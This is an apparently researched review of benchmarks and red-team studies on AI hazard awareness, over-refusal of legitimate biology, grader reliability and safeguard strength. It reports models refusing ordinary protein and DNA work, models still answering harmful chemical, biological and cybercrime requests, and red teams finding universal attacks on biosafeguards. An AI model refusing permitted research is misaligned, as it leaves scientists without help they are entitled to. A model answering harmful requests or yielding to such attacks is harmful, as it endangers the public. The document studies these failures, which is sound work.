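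If models missed hazards because their training data included too little relevant text, giving them such text should help. Short notes on a question's general topic did help small models, raising the score of Vicuna 13B, an old open-weight model, by 23 percentage points, but the larger commercial models gained little or did worse. Retrieved safety documents also lowered the accuracy of most models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Zhou and colleagues suspect that accurate but general material distracted the models from the details of the scene. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on the paper, points out that retrieval is one of the first remedies developers try.

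Missing knowledge therefore seems to explain small models' errors better than large models' errors. But by design, the notes did not cover the specific question, so a large model could still have lacked a specific fact.

Training a small model, Llama 3 8B, to list hazards brought it close to DeepSeek-R1 on that task. It also improved the model's predictions of consequences more than training on consequences did. Awareness can evidently carry over from one kind of safety question to another, although both kinds used the same sort of scene.

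### Judging research and declining to help with it

A model that can spot a fire hazard may still not recognise misuse. *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) came closer to testing this by asking models whether research scenarios were ethical, yes or no. The scenarios cover eight areas of research ethics, including dual-use research, animal testing and genetic modification. An OpenAI model wrote the scenarios from academic reviews, and the researchers checked them by hand.

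Three general-purpose models scored between 96% and 100% in every area, while four models specialised in science scored between 42% and 88%. Part of that gap may come from the test format. Darwin 1.5, a model for chemistry and materials science, judged 58% of the dual-use scenarios correctly at first and 90% after seeing two worked examples. Two examples are unlikely to have taught it research ethics, so it probably already had much of the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it or to answer in the expected form.

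The same seven models also received prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Comparing the two results shows that judgement and refusal are only loosely connected.

| Model | Dual-use scenarios judged correctly | Harmful answers, chemical and biological requests | Harmful answers, cybercrime requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99% | 0% | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 4% | 41% |
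| Llama 4 Scout | 99% | 14% | 53% |
| SciGLM-6B (science) | 79% | 92% | 39% |
| Darwin 1.5 (science) | 58% | 14% | 6% |
| Galactica (science) | 52% | 56% | 17% |
| FORGE-L (science) | 45% | 70% | 17% |

SciGLM was the best of the specialised models at ethical judgement, yet it gave harmful answers to nearly all the chemical and biological requests. Darwin was worse at ethical judgement but gave far fewer harmful answers, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge to help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Scout recognised almost every unethical dual-use project but still assisted with many cybercrime requests. The percentages imply fewer than 30 requests in each category, so the individual rates are imprecise.

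A question about ethics also cues the model to look for ethical problems. Real requests seldom contain such a cue, so near-perfect scores on the scenarios probably overstate how often these models would notice a problem unprompted. The scores are also too close to 100% to show differences between general-purpose models.

### The same task at different levels of risk

RefusalBench consists of requests for scientific help, without the prompt to think about ethics. Weidener and colleagues, all at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, built its 47 matched sets around computational work on proteins. The requests within a set differ only in the protein. The benign version is about an ordinary human protein, the borderline version is about a protein from a serious pathogen, and the dual-use version is about a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism.

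The huge spread in overall refusal rates among the 19 models, which they tested in May 2026, doesn't show which models refused the right prompts. For that the researchers used Youden's J, a measure borrowed from medical testing:

$$J = \text{share of hazardous prompts refused} - \text{share of harmless prompts refused}$$

Suppose two models each receive 100 hazardous and 100 harmless prompts. The first refuses 95 hazardous and 90 harmless prompts, so its overall refusal rate is 92.5% but its J is only $0.95 - 0.90 = 0.05$. The second refuses 70 hazardous and 10 harmless prompts, so its overall rate is 40% and its J is $0.70 - 0.10 = 0.60$. A refusal from the first model is almost no evidence that a prompt was hazardous, even though the model looks safer if one counts refusals. J is 0 for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing.

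The table gives results for eight of the models, in order of overall refusal rate. J compares the dual-use prompts with the benign ones. The "Openly harmful" column comes from a separate set of 15 requests, none with a legitimate purpose, for help in making something more harmful.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign | Dual-use | Openly harmful | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 |
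| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 32.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.7% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, refused most often and hardly distinguished between the levels of risk. Grok 4.20 had the highest J of all 19 models but only the seventh-highest overall refusal rate.

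J weights a missed hazard and a false refusal equally, which few biosecurity specialists would accept. Grok answered 18% of the dual-use prompts and Sonnet 4.6 answered none. If dual-use and benign prompts were equally common, Sonnet would be the better choice for anyone who considers a missed hazard more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false refusal. In real use, harmless questions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, which increases the total harm from false refusals and strengthens the case for Grok.

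A model shouldn't necessarily refuse every dual-use prompt, since these prompts have a legitimate research purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Nemotron 3 Super refused most of the openly harmful requests but few of the dual-use ones, so they clearly respond to a harmful purpose. Their low refusal rates on dual-use prompts could mean that they didn't recognise the subject as hazardous, or that they did but treated the research as acceptable.

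The partial answers suggest that models recognised a hazard at least some of the time. Gemini partly answered 64% of the dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues found nine models that refused fewer than half of these prompts but partly answered at least a tenth of them. About a third of this group's 540 partial answers raised a safety concern but still gave some help. Some developers may want that outcome, since safe-completion training teaches a model to leave out dangerous detail when it can answer safely. Nobody has graded how dangerous these partial answers were.

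A model that almost never refuses may still be capable of caution. In a smaller experiment, the researchers varied the general instructions that models received before each prompt. The refusal rates of Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro changed by 27 to 87 percentage points, mainly when the instructions told them to refuse if in doubt. These rates cover prompts at all levels of risk, so they don't show whether the extra refusals were for the right prompts.

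### Over-refusal in biological research

Anthropic's four models refused 44% of RefusalBench's benign prompts on average, compared with 13% for the other developers' models. Anthropic's models refused 10% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of those about designing an enzyme, although all these prompts concerned human proteins. A filter that looked only for the names of dangerous organisms could not produce this difference. Weidener and colleagues think it reflects a policy of greater caution about work whose results are easier to apply. They accept that keywords could also explain it, since some describe a task rather than an organism.

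The researchers' comparison of successive Claude models shows how extra caution can be wasted. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 already refused all of the dual-use prompts, along with about a third of the benign ones. Opus 4.7 still refused all of the dual-use prompts but also refused 77% of the benign ones, so its J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Opus 4.8 refused 57% of benign prompts, according to a later entry on the leaderboard that Weidener and colleagues maintain, although a partly different panel of automated graders judged its answers.

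How often a model refuses harmless prompts also depends on what a test counts as ordinary biology. Opus 4.7 refused only about a fifth of the harmless prompts in BioTIER, which are mostly shorter and more conceptual. A student asking textbook questions could therefore be refused much less often than a protein engineer using the same model.

In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes Claude Opus refusing elementary questions about DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. In a September comparison, Opus 5.5 refused a question about a laboratory method used in identifying microbes in patients' samples. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, as did four leading open-weight models. A molecular biologist gave Opus 5's answer 75% and the best open-weight answers 85%. One question is little evidence of how often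 such refusals happen, but the researcher only had to switch to another model to get an answer, so it's hard to see how the refusal improved safety.

Over-refusal can also change quickly after release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. Such an abrupt change in a released model more likely comes from an adjusted filter than from new knowledge of biology.

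Models also over-refuse without any filter. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared models' activations for correct refusals and over-refusals on general tasks. The internal signal for correct refusals was similar across tasks, while the signal for over-refusals varied by task. The two kinds of refusal already looked different in the early layers. A model may therefore contain enough information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and still refuse both. If the same holds in science, developers may have to correct over-refusal separately in each field. Similarly, harmless political examples did little to reduce refusals of harmless requests on other subjects.

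### Tasks that separate wording from danger

In RefusalBench, the hazard and its name change together, so a filter that recognises the names of dangerous organisms and toxins could score well without deeper understanding. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues tried to separate the hazard from its name in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (July 2026). Fourteen specialists adapted published research into 61 routine tasks, many of which contain alarming vocabulary. They also wrote 46 red-team tasks, each a fictional project with a real biosecurity hazard that the wording does not reveal, so an AI agent has to analyse the science to find it.

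An agent that recognises hazards should refuse the red-team tasks and complete most of the routine ones, while an agent whose refusals depend on vocabulary should tend to do the reverse. The researchers tested ten models from four developers. They ran six of the models in two agent programs, for 16 configurations in all, and repeated every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. The routine rate was higher in nearly every configuration, so J was negative in those cases.

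Configurations that refused more of the hidden hazards also refused more legitimate research. Across the 16 configurations, the two rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Wintermute and colleagues think both kinds of refusal have a single trigger, the surface text of the request. Routine tasks contain many words that a filter might flag, and red-team tasks still contain some technical language associated with dual-use research, so a more sensitive filter would block more of both.

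The correlation alone doesn't show that, because the two rates would also rise together if developers had equally good hazard detectors but set them to different levels of strictness. However, models with good detectors would refuse more red-team tasks than routine ones at every setting, and most of these configurations did the opposite. The correlation is also weaker evidence than 16 data points suggest, because half the configurations use Anthropic's models and many probably share a filter.

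The source of the refusals supports the wording explanation. In most configurations, the developer's filter refused more tasks than the model did. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined 4%. The filter blocked these tasks before the agent had analysed anything, so its decisions could not have depended on the results. The gap between routine and red-team refusals also widened from the first to the third of the four biosafety levels, which are a standard ranking of laboratory precautions. Legitimate work on more dangerous organisms was refused more often, without a matching rise in refusals of tasks with hidden hazards.

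The specialists chose tasks whose wording suggests the opposite of their actual danger, so these figures don't mean that models generally refuse harmless biology more often than dangerous biology. The leading models refused nearly all of RefusalBench's openly harmful requests. Some routine tasks also carry enough dual-use risk that a cautious developer might reasonably want to restrict them.

### What reasoning adds

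The researchers next asked the agents to judge whether each task should go ahead, and told them that a task might or might not raise a biosecurity concern. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when they were simply given the tasks to do. To count as correct, a rejection had to name a risk that a human reviewer had identified.

The improvement is small, and it may have come with more rejections of routine tasks. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20% of the routine tasks when asked to judge them, but declined only 4% when asked to do them. The question may have made it more likely to reject any task, hazardous or not. Wintermute and colleagues call the estimates preliminary, because filters blocked so many runs that few of the models' own decisions remained.

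A later result is more encouraging. In September 2026 LatchBio, which helped create the test, ran it again on an updated version of xAI's Grok 4.6. The model refused more than half of the red-team tasks and completed more than half of the routine ones, whichever agent program it ran in. No other model the company tested had done both. Nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning, and the model did about equally well at low and high biosafety levels. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 had done much worse.

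Passing 50% on both measures is a modest threshold, though, because an agent that tossed a coin for every task would score about 50% on each. Passing guarantees only a J above zero. LatchBio ranks Grok first by a weighted sum of the two rates, but its announcement does not give the rates. The company sells software to biologists, so it has a commercial interest in models that complete biologists' work. Even so, the result is good evidence that a model can find hidden hazards through its own analysis without refusing most legitimate research.

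### Missing awareness or blunt filters?

Most of the false refusals in BioSecBench-Refusal, and probably most of Claude's in RefusalBench, come from imprecise filters. Nearly all of Claude's refusals in RefusalBench had the same stated reason, and all its refusals of openly harmful requests were blocks by Anthropic's systems. Teaching the underlying model more biology would do little to prevent such refusals, but a more precise classifier or verified access for scientists could reduce them.

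Missed hazards are better evidence that a model lacks awareness of danger. GPT-5.5 and Grok were judging the red-team tasks for safety, yet they identified fewer than one hazard in five. Most of those misses seem to be real failures to recognise danger. But they don't show that the models were trained on too little material about the subjects, because finding each hazard took extended analysis as well as knowledge. Grok 4.6's improvement suggests that better analysis can prevent some of the misses.

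A model that raises a concern but helps anyway has recognised the hazard, so more knowledge may not change its behaviour. The same is true of the general-purpose models that judged dual-use research almost perfectly but still answered harmful requests. Their developers would need to teach them what to withhold once they recognise a hazard.

These causes lead to different predictions for small sciences. A filter that depends on vocabulary could miss hazards in a field that nobody thought to include, however much the model has read about that field. A filter that blocks nearly all biology, as Fable 5's did at launch, avoids that gap but hinders everyone who works in biology. A model's own awareness of hazards should depend more on what its pretraining text contains about the field's dangers. None of these tests recorded how much text or how many safety examples its subjects had, so they can't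 show which of these problems is worse in small fields.

A developer could test this by switching off its filters in a secure setting and using tasks from well-documented and little-documented fields. It would ask the model to do each task, then judge whether the task is safe, and then answer a factual question about the hazard. If the model fails the factual question, it probably lacks the knowledge. If it answers correctly but judges the task safe, it has failed to connect the knowledge to the request. If it judges the task dangerous after agreeing to do it, it can recognise the hazard but failed to refuse.

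## Can tests in specialised sciences be graded reliably?

Most of the refusal rates and harm scores in these comparisons come from an automated grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. A grader's training text is much like that of the models it grades, so it may also contain little about a small science. If the grader can't interpret an answer correctly, its score may depend on the tone or vocabulary instead. Automated graders detect plain refusals well but are much less reliable at scoring harm, and their errors can create or hide a moderate difference between two sciences.

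### Detecting a refusal is easier than judging harm

A grader needs little scientific knowledge to recognise a plain refusal. The refusal detector in *SciHazard* agreed with hand labels on 498 of 500 answers, even though the sample contained extra borderline cases. For BioSecBench-Refusal, Wintermute and colleagues identified filter blocks from the fixed messages or codes that developers' systems return, so they needed a grader only for refusals by the model itself.

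BioTIER's graders had a harder task, because they had to determine whether an answer contained the specific information the user wanted. Marshall and colleagues report that the three graders reached consensus on about 96% of the answers they judged. They may have been right less often than that, because three small models could all mistake a vague answer about an obscure subject for a specific one.

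Graders agree more when they have clear criteria. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models go along with breaches of research integrity. Two graders with the same written criteria agreed on 96.3% of about 20,500 answers. They agreed least on covert prompts, as did human reviewers.

Graders do worse when judging specialist advice. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to questions in their field. Automated graders made the same choice as the experts 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Those graders are now old, and some of the disagreement may reflect differences of opinion among the experts.

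### How well experts agree about harm

*SciHazard* had three PhD candidates from the relevant field independently grade each answer to a set of 173 high-risk questions. They checked the answer's claims against the literature, worked out what it would enable someone to do, and looked for gaps that would stop it from working. This took an average of 1.47 hours per item, plus 0.62 hours for each of two rounds of review. Grading every answer this way would be impractical, since 31 systems answering 2,400 harmful questions produce 74,400 answers, which would take one expert about 109,000 hours to grade.

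The experts gave each answer three ratings. One was for whether the answer would work in practice, another for how much it added to public knowledge, and the last for its overall harm. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how much the experts disagreed and $D_e$ is how much they would have disagreed if someone had shuffled their ratings at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The single harm rating had an alpha of 0.568, so the experts disagreed 43% as much as chance would predict. When the researchers calculated harm from the two narrower ratings, alpha rose to 0.832, or 17% as much disagreement as chance.

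The researchers attribute this to experts giving different weight to how detailed an answer is and how severe the danger is. One expert may be more worried by a detailed answer about a minor danger, and another by a vague answer about an extreme one. If the two are rated separately, experts don't have to decide which matters more.

The 0.832 probably overstates the benefit of splitting the rating. *SciHazard* calculates harm as

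$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8}$$

where $H$ is the severity of the question from 1 to 5, $R$ is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise, and $E$ and $N$ are the two narrower ratings, each from 1 to 4. All three experts' scores use the same $H$, which builds in some agreement. An answer to a question of severity 5 scores at least 1.25, and an answer to a question of severity 1 scores at most 1, however the experts rate them. The separate ratings give a fairer comparison. Their alphas were 0.811 for whether the answer would work and 0.768 for what it added, still well above 0.568. But the experts also had detailed definitions for these two scales, while the levels of the overall scale had labels such as "minor harm". Better instructions may account for part of the improvement.

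### Graders that don't notice a wrong answer

*SciHazard* automates parts of the experts' procedure. A model judges whether an answer would work by writing a ten-item checklist from the question and material it finds online, then comparing the answer with the list. It judges what the answer adds by extracting up to ten technical claims and searching for each one to see how easily the public could find it.

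This brought the automated ratings closer to the experts'. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, agreement on whether an answer would work rose from 0.55 to 0.76 (1 is again perfect and 0 is chance). Agreement on what the answer added rose from 0.40 to 0.72, but only to 0.52 if the grader could not search. Searching can evidently make up for some missing expertise. It may help less in a small science, where a search could miss the few relevant papers and make an established fact look new.

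The researchers also made three altered versions of the answers to 200 harmful questions. The first changed critical details so that the answer would no longer work, the second added irrelevant scientific-sounding material, and the third added safety warnings. A good grader should lower its harm score for the first version and keep it about the same for the other two. The table shows the average change in score when Qwen3.5-35B graded the answers.

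| Grading method | Answer made wrong | Irrelevant material added | Warnings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | −2% | +17% | +5% |
| SafetyScore (one overall rating, focused on science) | −22% | +36% | +14% |
| StrongReject | −40% | +12% | +6% |
| DeepReject | −29% | −26% | −13% |
| *SciHazard*'s method | −27% | +1% | −1% |

The simplest grader's scores hardly changed when the answers became wrong, but they rose when the answers contained more scientific-sounding text. SafetyScore detected the errors in this test, except when Gemini did the grading. When Gemini graded with StrongReject, adding only a warning lowered scores by 54%. The *SciHazard* team designed both its method and this test, so an independent check would be useful.

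*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording also sways safety graders. Combining several graders reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

These errors could make a small science look more or less dangerous than it is. If a model knows little about the field and invents a confident answer, a grader that can't detect the mistakes may count it as harmful. The same grader may pass a correct and dangerous answer as routine science if it is written in plain technical language.

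### How accurate was SOSBench's grader?

Jiang and colleagues compared eight graders with human labels before choosing one for SOSBench. They took 1,200 answers from six models. An existing tool, LlamaGuard, had classed half of these answers as unsafe. They labelled the answers themselves without seeing LlamaGuard's verdicts, and discarded any they were unsure about.

| Grader | Agreement with human labels |
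|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 44% |
| WildGuard | 62% |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 64% |
| LlamaGuard | 85% |
| GPT-5 with a written policy | 85% |

The other three graders were OpenAI models that used the same written policy as GPT-5 and scored between 80% and 84%. GPT-5 scored very slightly higher than LlamaGuard, so the researchers used it for the main results. Its 85% may be too high, because the discarded answers were probably the hardest to grade. The researchers may also have missed some of the same things as GPT-5 in fields outside their expertise.

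The published statistics imply that about 57% of the labelled answers were unsafe. A tool that labelled every answer safe would therefore have been right about 43% of the time, almost the same as OpenAI's moderation tool. The statistics also imply that GPT-5 caught about 98% of the unsafe answers but wrongly flagged about 31% of the safe ones, while LlamaGuard caught about 80% and wrongly flagged about 9%. The two graders have nearly the same accuracy, but GPT-5 would tend to report higher violation rates.

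The 31% can't apply to every model, though. If it did, even a model that never gave a harmful answer would have a reported violation rate of at least 31%, yet Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning scored 10.6%. GPT-5 presumably makes fewer mistakes when grading models that refuse plainly. Jiang and colleagues don't report GPT-5's grading accuracy for each science, which is needed to compare the sciences.

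### Open safety classifiers on specialised biology

Llama Guard is one of several free safety classifiers that developers can use as graders or filters. In August 2026, LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reported a test of six such classifiers on 73 biology problems from BioSecBench-Refusal. Overall accuracy ranged from about 28% to 58%, and Llama Guard 4 scored highest. One classifier's score depended on a threshold set by the user, but it never got more than 40 of the 73 problems right.

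Forty of the problems were legitimate research, so a classifier that accepted everything would have scored 55%. The best classifier got only about three more problems right than that. The 28% score is doubtful because other figures that LatchBio gives for the same classifier imply about 52%, which is still worse than accepting everything.

LatchBio sells software to biologists, so it has a commercial interest in showing that current filters obstruct research. The problems were also unusually hard for classifiers, because finding the hidden hazards takes analysis and the classifiers had no software for it. The result therefore doesn't show how they would perform on ordinary harmful requests. But a high score on general safety tests clearly doesn't make a classifier a reliable grader of specialised biology.

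### How grader error creates or hides a difference

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the effect of grader error. In terms of harm, the reported rate is

$$r = t \cdot s + (1 - t) \cdot f$$

where $t$ is the true share of harmful answers, $s$ is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags.

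The table illustrates this for two sciences with invented numbers. In the first pair, the grader overreacts to the small science's vocabulary. In the second, it misses half of the small science's hazards.

| | True rate $t$ | Caught $s$ | Wrongly flagged $f$ | Reported rate $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large science | 20% | 95% | 5% | 23% |
| Small science, vocabulary alarms the grader | 20% | 95% | 30% | 43% |
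| | | | | |
| Large science | 20% | 95% | 5% | 23% |
| Small science, grader misses hazards | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The first pair shows a gap of 20 percentage points that doesn't exist, and the second hides a real one. Testing more questions would not help, because these errors don't average out. If the grader had the same $s$ and $f$ in both sciences, the reported gap would be the true gap multiplied by $s - f$. As long as $s$ was larger than $f$, the reported gap would be too small but have the right sign.

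*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which two automated graders ranked two models in the wrong order. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the graders rated it 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate. Both graders were poor at judging biology answers, and worse with Gemma's. For each model, they also did worse in biology than in mathematics. The study graded correctness rather than harm, but the same formula applies to both.

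### Which published comparisons survive?

Differences between models on the same questions are mostly reliable. BioTIER's refusal rates run from 5.6% to 96.4%, and no plausible grader error could produce a gap that large. *SciHazard*'s refusal rates of 82.2% for o3 and 18.8% for GPT-5.4 are also reliable, because its detector identified refusals accurately. The harm scores for their answers, 3.37 for o3 and 1.78 for GPT-5.4, differ by about seven times the grader's average error of 0.23 on expert-scored answers. Small differences, such as the one between o3's 3.37 and Grok 4.1 Fast's 3.42, are not a meaningful basis for ranking models.

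For some models, SOSBench's finding of more violations in pharmacology probably holds despite grader error. GPT-4.1 had a violation rate of 85.0% in pharmacology and 37.4% in biology. For the true rates to be equal, the grader would have had to wrongly flag about 77% of the harmless pharmacology answers and none of the harmless biology ones, and 77% is far more than the 31% in the study of graders. For GPT-5, whose rates were 41.8% and 10.8%, the corresponding figure is about 35%, so grader error could account for more of the gap. Nearly every model did worst in pharmacology, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the same grader judged them all and could have made the same mistake each time.

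The smaller gaps between sciences aren't reliable, because grading errors alone could explain them. Across the 26 models, the average violation rate was 56% in medicine and 46% in biology. That gap could appear if the grader wrongly flagged 19% of harmless answers in medicine and none in biology. The differences between biology, chemistry, physics and psychology are even smaller.

BioTIER found that most models answered every prompt on one theme, a result that is probably too consistent to be a grading error. The results for the small specialised models that did badly on SOSBench are less certain, because some of their answers may have sounded harmful but wouldn't have worked.

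### The cost of checking the grader

If specialists label a sample of answers, researchers can estimate $s$ and $f$ and correct the reported rate:

$$t = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

In the invented example, the corrected rate for the small science with the alarming vocabulary is $(0.43 - 0.30)/(0.95 - 0.30) = 0.20$, which is the true rate. The correction works only if the error rates are right for the answers being graded. Fiedler shows that using one set of error rates for both models in the biology comparison made the result even worse, at 33.0 and 21.8 points in the wrong direction. Researchers would therefore need labels for each science and, ideally, for each model.

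In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers are enough to estimate a rate to within about five percentage points. At *SciHazard*'s pace, labelling that many would take one specialist nearly 300 hours for one model in one science. Labelling answers simply as harmful or harmless would take less time, but some small fields may not have enough willing specialists even for that. A more practical study would compare one large science with one small one, using two or three models.

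## What have red teams found about safeguards in different domains?

Red teams have found biological safeguards much harder to defeat than most others, at least in the best-protected products. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one leading system's biological safeguards, and more than 7 hours for another system released six months later. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into them. This is the main alternative to the explanation that safeguards are weak where training data is scarce, although under either explanation many small sciences would have weak protection.

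### Who does the testing

The institute works with leading AI companies to red-team their safeguards. Its experts pose as attackers and try to extract answers that break the companies' policies.

Developers also recruit specialists in biology and chemistry. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a panel of experts in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence. The experts generally worked with an early version of the model without safeguards, so their ratings measure how much the model could help an attacker, not how well it refuses. They rated uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The biology experts' median rating was 2 (saves an expert meaningful time). Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With panels this small, the result can depend heavily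 on who takes part.

Giving every model the same fixed set of questions makes results easier to compare, but it can only find failures that the question writers thought to test for. A red-teamer can respond to what the model writes, return to a weak answer and pursue a long, multi-step task. Subject experts can also recognise a wrong answer. In Anthropic's tests, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward.

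Red-teaming can also measure how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. Two models that refuse the same share of a question set may differ greatly in how long they withstand a determined expert. The automated attack on SOSBench showed that a model's violation rate can be low only until someone tries to defeat its safeguards.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The institute's experts found a universal attack on both systems, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests. They have done so for every system they have tested. They defeated the first system using a publicly known weakness. For the second, they had to develop a new attack, which took about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the stronger safeguards slowed the experts down but did not make the system secure. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

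The comparison uses one result for each of two unnamed systems, possibly from different developers, so it can't establish a general trend. The UK AI Security Institute also notes that it measured whether the systems complied, not whether their answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

Safeguards were weaker in most categories other than biological misuse. Experts took much longer to get past the same model's safeguards on biological misuse than on another kind of misuse. Red teams quickly got past the safeguards on open-weight models, and developers can't repair those safeguards on copies that other people run.

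Protection also varied within categories, and systems answered some malicious requests without any attack. This is the institute's most relevant finding for small sciences, because a category as broad as biological misuse contains many specialities. But the institute does not disclose which requests were answered or how common they were, so scarce training data is only one possible cause. The universal attacks are less informative about small fields, because when an attack works on many requests, it is hard to tell which ones had weaker protection to begin with.

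### Developers' effort as the explanation

According to the UK AI Security Institute, differences between systems' safeguards usually depend on how much a company has invested in building, testing and deploying defences, and on which products it gives the strongest ones. Safeguards in biology improved after new methods of safety training, real-time monitoring, and more work to find and quickly fix universal attacks. Some monitoring models cover only one category of misuse, which leaves systems easier to attack in the other categories.

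A shortage of pretraining text can't easily explain the difference between 10 minutes and 7 hours. The amount of text about biology hardly changed in six months, and large text collections cover much the same material whoever assembles them.

The institute also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The $R^2$ was 0.097, so capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. This suggests that greater knowledge does not make models much safer. However, the competition covered many kinds of malicious request to AI agents, not biology in particular. The analysis also compared whole models, so a single model could still have weaker safeguards in the subjects it knows least about.

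The institute published no measure of effort, such as spending, staff numbers or the number of safety examples. Its explanation is the informed judgement of people who work closely with developers, and nobody has tested it directly. The institute also suggests that some kinds of misuse are easier to block because they resemble fewer legitimate activities. That may explain part of biology's lead, but legitimate and dangerous biology are similar enough that strong safeguards have also blocked legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic eased the model's near-total block on biology by rewriting its classifier's rules over several weeks. The company chose both the strict start and the later relaxation, and neither required a change to the pretraining text.

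Cybersecurity is the other main domain where Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 extra safeguards, and these have also held up well against red teams. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours testing the model and sent over 6,500 requests. Anthropic reports that the firm found no universal attack and got no complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone. Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker that obtained useful information for two of 200 queries. These figures aren't comparable with the institute's times because the tasks and testers were different. They fit the effort explanation, but plentiful training data could also have helped, since software security is heavily documented.

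### How risk thresholds direct that effort

Developers decide where to concentrate their work partly by setting risk thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new type. For models it treats as CB-1, the company uses real-time classifiers, controls on who is exempt from the classifiers, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and security against theft of the model's weights.

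In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It still gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5, so the thresholds guide the company's decisions but don't fully determine them.

The thresholds also influence what developers test. All three of Anthropic's automated tests for CB-1 concern viruses, although its classifiers cover more of biology. OpenAI divides science more finely when it measures usefulness than when it measures risk. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a version of its life-sciences model, groups the usefulness tests under separate headings for medicinal chemistry, genomics and quantitative biology, and applied life sciences. The risk tests have a single heading for all of biology and chemistry, alongside separate headings for cybersecurity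 and AI self-improvement.

Neither of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how much text exists about a subject. CB-2 could draw attention to small sciences, because it concerns expertise that few people have. In one exercise related to this threshold, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, three had general microbiologists, and all of them used the model. The specialist teams scored marginally higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a current model can supply much of the expertise a biologist lacks outside their own speciality.

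These thresholds don't cover illegal drugs, and two models handled requests about them less safely than Opus 5 did. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its extra safeguards on harmful requests from 16 policy areas. It gave harmless responses to 94.7% of them, compared with 96.3% for Opus 5, and most of the difference came from requests about illegal substances. Opus 5.5 also did slightly worse than Opus 5, again mainly on illegal substances.

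Scarce pretraining text is an unlikely cause, as with the weak pharmacology results on SOSBench. Strict grading explains some of the failures, since many flagged answers discouraged drug use but included practical detail meant to reduce harm. When Fable 5.1 ran with the standing instructions Anthropic uses on its consumer website, its overall rate of harmless responses rose to 99.5%. The model evidently had enough knowledge to handle most of the requests safely, but did not always apply it without those instructions.

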